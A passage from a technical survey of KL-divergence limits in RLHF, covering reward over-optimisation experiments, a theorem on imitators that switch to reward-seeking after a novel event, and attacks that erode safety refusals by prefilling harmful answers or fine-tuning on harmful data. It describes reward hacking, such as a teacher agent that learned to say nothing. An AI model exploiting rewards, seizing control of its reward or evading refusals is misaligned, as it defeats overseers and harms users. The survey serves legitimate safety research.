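More training data would reduce that 1%, but Cohen and colleagues prove in their main theorem that even an ideal learner need not solve the problem. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computable model of the person's behaviour. It gives each model an initial weight of $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the length of its program in bits, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the person.

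Suppose an event occurs that has never happened before. For each program that predicts the person, there is a longer program that makes identical predictions until this event and then switches to pursuing high reward. Because their past predictions are identical, past data cannot change their relative weights. If the switch takes $\Delta$ extra bits to write, the longer program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the shorter one.

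Adding up over all the programs, the imitator must give any sequence of reward-seeking actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The log ratio between the two is therefore at most $\Delta \ln 2$ for every sequence, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reward-seeking policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \ln 2 \text{ nats}.$$

The printed theorem divides by $\ln 2$, but the proof requires multiplying by it. The extra length $\Delta$ covers descriptions of the event and the reward function, a number that encodes the target reward, and a fixed amount of code for searching through policies. It doesn't include an action-by-action description of the reward-seeking behaviour, because the instruction "find whatever scores highest" is short even if the resulting behaviour is elaborate and the person would never engage in it.

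The bound doesn't grow with how long the policy pursues reward. More training data doesn't shrink it either, though simple events do become less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. A policy could also imitate the person until a suitable event occurs, adding no KL divergence while it waits, and then switch to pursuing reward.

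The argument matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires dangerous behaviour, such as taking control of the process that assigns the reward. Cohen and colleagues cite other work for this assumption and do not prove it themselves.

The theorem's practical importance depends on the size of $\Delta$. A budget of 10 nats is equivalent to 14.4 bits, which is too little code for a planning algorithm. If the switch took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, too large to show that an unsafe policy could fit within a budget of 10. Over 100,000 tokens, however, 693 nats is only 0.007 nats per token, so a system that acts over a long period could reach that total with a small divergence on each token. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about generous budgets over a system's lifetime, but it gives no reason to think that a tight budget on a short answer will fail.

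Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, and real language models resemble it only to the extent that they favour simple patterns. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so its failure should make us wary of better learners in general. Like the heavy-tail theorem, their theorem proves that a bad policy exists within the constraint, but not that training would find it.

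### The teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model not fine-tuned to follow instructions. They set up a conversation in which the agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the reference policy. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

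They first tried a constant KL penalty per token but could not find a suitable coefficient. Either the agent discovered a high-reward strategy and the reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. So they built a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to produce the same silence and succeeded only part of the time.

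GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. It judged Mixtral's original teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%, and it judged the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo is weak by later standards, but the transcripts leave little doubt that the teaching had become worse.

A policy that always behaves in a particular way can stay within 10 nats of Mixtral only if Mixtral behaves that way at least once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, which imitates human behaviour.

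The experiment supports the claims that an imitator assigns some probability to simple behaviours that people avoid, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this with little KL divergence from the imitator. It does not show that high-reward policies are simple in general, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one 10-nat agent because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results describe what happens when optimisation succeeds. The failure was harmless, and the sentiment score was an obviously poor measure of teaching.

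### Total KL and KL per token

Most of the divergence in these conversations occurred in the first few replies. Once a transcript contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so each additional one adds almost no divergence.

Suppose the reference model gives an empty first reply with probability 1 in 1,000. After an empty first reply, it gives an empty second one with probability 1/2, and after two or more empty replies in a row, it gives another with probability 99%. A fine-tuned model that always gives empty replies then has a total KL divergence from the reference of 7.7 nats over ten replies and 8.6 nats over a hundred. The average per reply falls from 0.77 nats to 0.086, even though every reply is empty in both cases.

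Cohen and colleagues confirmed this by doubling the episode length to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the divergence allowed per token. If behavior depended on the average per token, the agents should have behaved more like Mixtral. Instead, the 10-nat agent left about the same share of its replies empty as before, and the 20-nat agent left a larger share empty.

A limit per token is thus a poor safeguard for long texts. A limit of 0.04 nats per token allows about 10 nats over a 256-token conversation but 400 over a 10,000-token task, which is enough to allow many abrupt changes in behaviour. A safety limit therefore has to apply to the whole episode. The average per token is still useful for comparing how much two training runs changed a model's general style.

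### A more cautious reference

Cohen and colleagues compare KL divergence with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities. A limit of 0.1 on that distance lets a policy move 10% of its probability to any response, including one that the reference would never give. They prove that, under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward. When maximal reward is dangerous, this is the worst possible choice, and the policy makes it even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that the reference would never take, and Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that developers should abandon it.

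They propose changing the reference. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all plausible models of the person. A pessimistic imitator, which Cohen and other colleagues developed earlier, gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. If three plausible models assign probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and zero to an action, an equally weighted average is 0.7%, but the pessimistic probability is zero.

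As long as the correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the person's own. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{pessimistic}}) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{person}}),$$

so a KL budget measured from the pessimistic imitator guarantees the same budget measured from the person. The probability that the correct model ever drops out of the plausible set can be as small as the designers choose, provided they keep the set broad enough. The guarantee still allows a policy to amplify anything that the person does occasionally, but it rules out whatever the person would never do.

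The pessimistic probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time, in the sense that the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But the system is less useful if it needs help at unpredictable moments, and it may never reach the best possible performance if it must resemble a human demonstrator.

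The greater obstacle is that Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute a pessimistic imitator, so they could not test one. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate one, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might omit the one model that would have ruled out the dangerous action.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward instead, which is easier to implement. The method fine-tunes a reward model to be cautious, so that a policy gains less from exploiting its mistakes. With the ordinary reward model, PPO performed much better with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic reward model, it performed better without the penalty, even though the policy moved far from its reference. A large KL divergence was therefore compatible with good behaviour in this experiment,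 whereas the Mixtral conversations showed bad behaviour despite a small divergence.

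## Experiments on over-optimising an imperfect reward

The proofs show that a policy can exploit a flawed reward while staying close to its reference, but not how often ordinary training produces such a policy. To find out, researchers have to measure the true reward at many points during optimisation. Using human judges is expensive because each point needs many comparisons. Most of the experiments below use another model as the judge, which is cheaper but limits what the results can show about safety.

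### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called them the gold reward. They used this gold model to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. After setting aside a tenth of the pairs for validation, they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold reward without using it in the optimisation.

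The errors in these proxies arise naturally, because each proxy is smaller than the gold model and was trained on a limited number of its labels. Kwa and colleagues, by contrast, added heavy-tailed error by hand.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero. Two curves fitted the average gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

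The positive coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and did not derive them. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training, although its proxy reward is much higher.

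The best-of-N formula also passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. (They calculated the divergence as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, about one nat less than the $\ln N$ used earlier.)

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. In the best-of-N formula, halving $b$ with $a$ unchanged doubles the peak reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. More training data for the proxy also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence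 for both.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because with such noise the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. The error then depends on the kind of response, as in Kwa and colleagues' explanation of over-optimisation with light tails.

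### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied β while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. A larger β made the KL divergence level off sooner but did not change the gold reward at any given divergence. A developer could therefore have obtained the same gold reward by training without a penalty and stopping early.

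The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This is expected mathematically, since the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has the highest proxy reward possible at its KL divergence. But the gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalised policies had a larger gap between the two scores. Someone who saw only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would have wrongly preferred these policies.

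Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used default PPO settings. In their runs without a penalty, PPO's limit on each update still slowed the drift from the starting model. They did not know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

A KL penalty is still useful as a form of early stopping. With a suitable β, training levels off by itself, whereas without a penalty it continues past the peak unless someone halts it. This may be why PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. But if Gao and colleagues' result holds generally, the penalty doesn't produce a better model at the same KL divergence. Choosing β then means choosing where to stop, and the right place depends on the quality of the proxy, which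 KL divergence doesn't measure.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise. Best-of-N searches close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. Without a penalty, each reinforcement learning update builds on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

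Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can move away from the reference in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Suppose the reference opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the new policy always writes "Sure". This harmless change produces a KL divergence of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. In the earlier flawed-reward example, raising the probability of a harmful answer from 0.1% to 5.2% produced only 0.16 nats.

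Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward than when it was plotted against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward. A KL divergence that was acceptable with one method is therefore no evidence that the same divergence is acceptable with another.

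### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods such as DPO skip the reward model and train the policy on pairs of responses. They rely on the formula for $\pi^*$, which can be rearranged to give the reward as $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when one compares a preferred response $y_w$ with a rejected response $y_l$, so training can minimise

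$$g\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

DPO uses the logistic loss for $g$. Among related methods, IPO uses a squared loss and SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the difference exceeds a fixed margin.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested all three methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β, and asked GPT-4 whether each model's summary was better than the one in the dataset. As KL divergence increased, the win rate generally rose and then fell. Runs with a small β often performed best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. IPO was less prone to this, and the largest model trained with IPO showed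 little or no over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape of the best-of-N curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning curve. The similar pattern therefore doesn't establish a common cause.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to responses missing from the data. Suppose a dataset contains only two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other preferring B to A, and C never appears. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, every policy that also does so minimises the loss. This is true at every β, because the loss compares the policy with its reference only on A and B. One such policy produces A and B half the time each, and another almost always produces C, which could be harmful.

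Training starts from the reference model, so it won't necessarily end at such a policy. But in a small artificial environment where Rafailov and colleagues could track every sequence, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. Ordinary training statistics would also have given little warning, since for DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at ranking the preference pairs had almost no relation to the quality of its summaries.

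### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimise, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Each possible response has a true reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The reference chooses among relevant responses without regard to their reward. The new policy can use $M$ comparisons and may have a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference. Its average gain in true reward then satisfies

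$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The part with $K$ follows from an identity used earlier. Since $J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, the objective can never exceed $\beta \ln Z$. Measure each reward from the reference's average, so that the average reward is the gain Δ. For normally distributed rewards, $Z = e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$, and therefore

$$\Delta - \beta K \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \Delta \le \beta K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

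This is true for every positive β, and the limit is lowest when $\beta = \sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Quadrupling the budget therefore only doubles the limit on the gain.

The term with $M$ comes from the limited information in the comparisons. They involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to any one prompt. They give no information about the other responses, so choosing among those brings no gain on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the relevant compared responses, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$ above their mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response instead.

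If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, the limits are as follows:

| Comparisons M | KL budget at which the bound stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 nats | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 nats | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 nats | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 nats | 4.7σ |

With 300,000 comparisons and a KL budget of 4 nats, the policy can gain at most 2.8σ. Raising the budget to 8.7 nats raises this limit to 4.2σ, but a larger budget gives no further gain. Ten times as much data increases the largest useful budget by only 2.3 nats.

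Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in step with $\ln(pM)$, and that a faster increase risks over-optimisation. Their theorem explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, they use an ideal proxy that gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. With that proxy, a larger budget never lowers the average true reward, so the fall that Gao and colleagues observed must come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal.

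Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the gold reward and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could produce on 128 new prompts. They selected responses by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, or reweighted the same samples to approximate the optimal policy $\pi^*$.

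The theory predicts that the highest gold reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise, and 95–96% when random noise reversed a third of them. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. Growth in proportion to $\ln M$ was harder to rule out, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range and is almost linear in $\ln M$ there. For the smallest proxy, the two fitted about equally well.

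These fits concern the amount of data and don't test the $\sqrt{K}$ part of the bound. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit may come partly from a wider range of topics. Because they only selected among the reference model's own responses, the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning would follow the same law.

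### What a gold reward can show about safety

A synthetic gold reward lets researchers measure the same policy thousands of times and change one thing at a time. They can use it to show that a proxy learned from limited data becomes unreliable under optimisation, and that this happens later with a better proxy. Gao and colleagues could not have compared so many proxies and values of β using human labellers.

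But a gold model also makes errors. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, best-of-N chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With N = 30,000, it chose a sentence about potholes as structural weaknesses, which had a gold reward of 0.55, so the experiment counted a wrong answer as an improvement.

Two reward models may also share weaknesses, especially if they have similar architectures or training data. An error that both make doesn't appear as a gap between their scores. Gao and colleagues say their setup therefore leaves out the difference between the labels and what people want. They also say the results may not transfer because reward models tend to agree with one another.

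The gold reward in this case did not measure safety. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness first, so the gold model may give harmful compliance a high score, and the policy with the highest gold reward is not necessarily the safest.

The curves also show averages, which can hide serious failures just as average safety costs can. If 1% of prompts are dangerous and training makes the policy answer half of them harmfully, with each harmful answer scoring two standard deviations below a refusal, the average gold reward falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, which a small improvement on ordinary prompts would offset.

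Gao and colleagues also expected their laws to break down for policies that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. The GPT-3 models of 2022 could not do this, so the curves are evidence about accidental exploitation. Anyone applying them to current agents would have to assume that deliberate exploitation follows the same pattern.

### A penalty that grows faster for rare responses

Some researchers replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. Like the Rényi divergence of order 2 that Zhang and colleagues tested, it makes large increases in the probability of rare responses expensive:

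$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals $\ln(1 + \chi^2)$. In the power-law example with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that a limit on chi-squared divergence protects the true reward. They assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation ρ, greater than zero, on the reference policy's behaviour. They say that reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy's. With $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ for the gains in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference, their theorem is

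$$\Delta \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta' - \sqrt{(1 - \rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that moving from the reference to a new policy changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Here the quantity is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The inequality requires only a finite variance, so it covers many heavy-tailed rewards for which a KL limit provides no guarantee.

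If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With a divergence of 4, the theorem guarantees only that the true reward falls by no more than 0.25 standard deviations. To use the guarantee, developers would need to estimate the correlation, which requires measuring the true reward on some of the reference model's outputs. The guarantee also applies only to the average true reward, so it doesn't rule out rare disasters.

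### How small changes in action lead to different outcomes

The theorem applies to the states and actions that a policy encounters over time, known as its occupancy measure. The usual KL penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in the same state. Two policies can choose similar actions in every state and still reach very different states, because small differences accumulate.

Suppose an insulin pump gives doses that vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit. A new policy gives 0.1 units less on average, with the same variation. The KL divergence between the two policies is $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$ nats per dose. After 400 doses, the patient has received 40 units less on average, which is twice the standard deviation of the total. After 10,000 doses, the shortfall is 1,000 units, or ten standard deviations, although the KL divergence per dose is still 0.005 nats.

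Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy typically left glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

They prove that no penalty on the divergence between actions, whichever divergence it uses, can guarantee that the true reward won't fall. Their theorem covers penalties that average the divergence over time. In the insulin example, the divergence totals 50 nats over 10,000 doses, so a KL budget for the whole episode would detect the drift. But that total also includes differences in actions that don't affect the patient, whereas a penalty on states measures changes in the patient's condition.

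### Results from five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulator, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the unpenalised policy had self-driving cars block the on-ramps to keep the motorway flowing. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. In a simple grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes but could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant seem watered. The other two environments were the glucose simulator and RLHF for a chatbot. In the chatbot environment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy.

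The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient found for each penalty. Higher values are better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL between actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared between actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
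| KL between states and actions visited | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared between states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |
| Chi-squared between states visited | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | n/a | 9.07 |
| Reference policy, no further training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the pandemic and glucose environments, penalties on actions left the policy roughly where it started, while penalties on what the policy encountered allowed real improvement. Most of the benefit in the glucose environment came from changing what was penalised, since KL and chi-squared divergence then gave similar results. Chi-squared divergence made a larger difference in the grid world. In traffic, however, penalising states alone did worse than the ordinary KL penalty on actions.

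For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, the distinction between actions and states disappears, because the policy does not affect which prompts it receives. The RLHF column therefore compares only the two divergences. The difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so it is weak evidence for chi-squared divergence. The distinction matters again when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then affect what it sees next.

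These results also depend on information that developers lack, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best coefficient for each penalty by looking at the true reward. They estimated the divergence between states with an additional neural network, which could have errors too. They did not train the chatbot directly on its supposed true reward because they found that enough optimisation could also exploit that reward model.

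### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) makes a small change to DPO to add a chi-squared penalty. If $z$ is the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, DPO compares $\beta \ln z$ for the preferred and rejected responses. The modified method, χPO, compares $\beta(z + \ln z)$ instead and clips very large differences. This corresponds to a penalty of β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence.

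The additional $z$ term matters most for responses that the new policy makes much more likely. The mixed penalty limits the increase to a factor roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, while the KL penalty allows a factor exponential in $1/\beta$. In the flawed-reward example at β = 0.2, the harmful answer's probability is 0.9% under the mixed penalty and 96% under the KL penalty.

The same restriction applies to equally rare good responses but hardly affects common ones. If the reference model produces a response half the time and that response deserves a reward 2 points higher than the alternatives, its probability rises above 99.9% with either penalty. The mixed penalty therefore suits a reference model that already behaves well most of the time, but is a poor choice for teaching a model something it almost never does.

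Huang and colleagues give a statistical reason for this caution. A reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy, so its training data contain little evidence about responses that policy rarely produces. The researchers prove that the model's typical error on a new policy's responses is at most about $\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$ times its error on the reference's responses. KL divergence gives no such bound. Given enough comparisons, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover adequately. For DPO, the data must cover every candidate policy.

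Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case in which the reference model gives a decent response half the time and an untested one 1 time in 2,000. The data contain no example of the untested response, and the reward model wrongly ranks it highest. With a KL penalty, the policy chooses the decent response at most 94% of the time, when β is about 0.145. The mixed penalty at β = 0.05 raises this to more than 99%. They also prove that, in examples of this kind, DPO's remaining error shrinks far more slowly than the mixed penalty's as the data grow, whatever β DPO uses.

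### Penalising steepness instead of distance

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) drop the limit on distance from the original model. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change in the response greatly changes the score. If true quality varies smoothly, the proxy must be wrong somewhere near such a peak. Their method therefore penalises the squared size of the gradient of the average proxy reward, which steers training towards flatter regions. It estimates the penalty's effect by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the model's parameters.

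One experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model with access to the correct answers as the judge. Without gradient regularisation, the gradient grew sharply just as the policy began to fool the judge, and the true reward collapsed, but adding the regularisation prevented this collapse. Gradient regularisation also did better than a KL penalty across the experiments, which included RLHF and rule-based rewards.

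Ackermann and colleagues also find that periodically resetting the reference to a more recent policy leads the policy to flatter regions where the reward model is more accurate. Resets allow the policy to keep moving away from the original model, so these results are further evidence that a policy can move far without exploiting its reward.

Their theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed variation, which language models do not have, and it doesn't cover regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. A reward model that overrates every harmful answer by the same 2 points has no sharp peak among those answers, so gradient regularisation would not specifically discourage them. Without a KL penalty, no term in the objective would favour the reference model's refusals.

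## Experiments on keeping an aligned model safe during fine-tuning

Many models are fine-tuned again after their developer has aligned them. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing defences, describes the usual arrangement, in which a provider hosts an aligned chat model and fine-tunes it on examples that a customer uploads. The provider doesn't repeat the expensive RLHF stage, so it relies on the model still refusing harmful requests after this fine-tuning. Researchers judge a defence by how often the tuned model answers new harmful prompts and by how well it performs the customer's task.

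To protect those refusals, the provider can add a KL penalty towards the aligned model to the cross-entropy loss. With the forward KL, the best policy has a simple form. If $d$ gives the probabilities of the next token in the customer's data after some piece of text, minimising the cross-entropy plus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{d + \beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1 + \beta},$$

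which is a weighted average of the data and the reference. Suppose the customer's answer to a dangerous request begins with "Sure", and the reference model begins that way 1% of the time. The best policy then begins with "Sure" 91% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$ and still 26% of the time at $\beta = 3$. A penalty on harmful examples only dilutes them.

A small share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data can make a model much less safe. In *SafeGrad*, the gradient-surgery paper discussed earlier, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, mostly sentiment classification. When 5% of the examples were harmful, a safety classifier flagged 34.9% of the model's answers to harmful prompts, and at 10% it flagged 51%. With 100 safe examples mixed in, the share of flagged answers was 3.1% when 5% of the data was harmful, but 37.5% when a quarter was. SafeGrad measures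 the KL divergence on the provider's 100 safety prompts and also removes the part of each update that conflicts with safety. It kept the share of flagged answers between 3.3% and 4.4% throughout, with accuracy about half a point lower than plain fine-tuning. Because SafeGrad changes both the safety loss and the update, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term. SafeGrad did less well in Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, where half the data was harmful.

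### Safety behaviour in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families, each with the pretrained model it came from. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at each position in the answer. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

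Safety training had mainly changed how these models began their answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained Llama-2, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train refusals. Human-written demonstrations don't begin with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never starts a harmful answer, so training seldom corrects how it would continue one. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 57% of the time.

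Fine-tuning on harmful data also changes the opening tokens most. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the fine-tuned model diverged most from the aligned model at the start of its answers. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found that, on unsafe prompts, models fine-tuned on telecommunications data differed from their unaligned base models in the first few tokens, then quickly converged towards those base models.

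Training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer, along with ordinary examples to preserve usefulness. This reduced the success rate of attacks that prefill the start of a harmful answer from 57% to 4.5%. It also increased the KL divergence from the pretrained model at later token positions. However, the resulting model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

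### Tighter limits on the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues therefore designed a fine-tuning objective that restricts the opening tokens most. For the token $y_t$ at position $t$, let

$$\Delta_t = \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. Their loss for that token is

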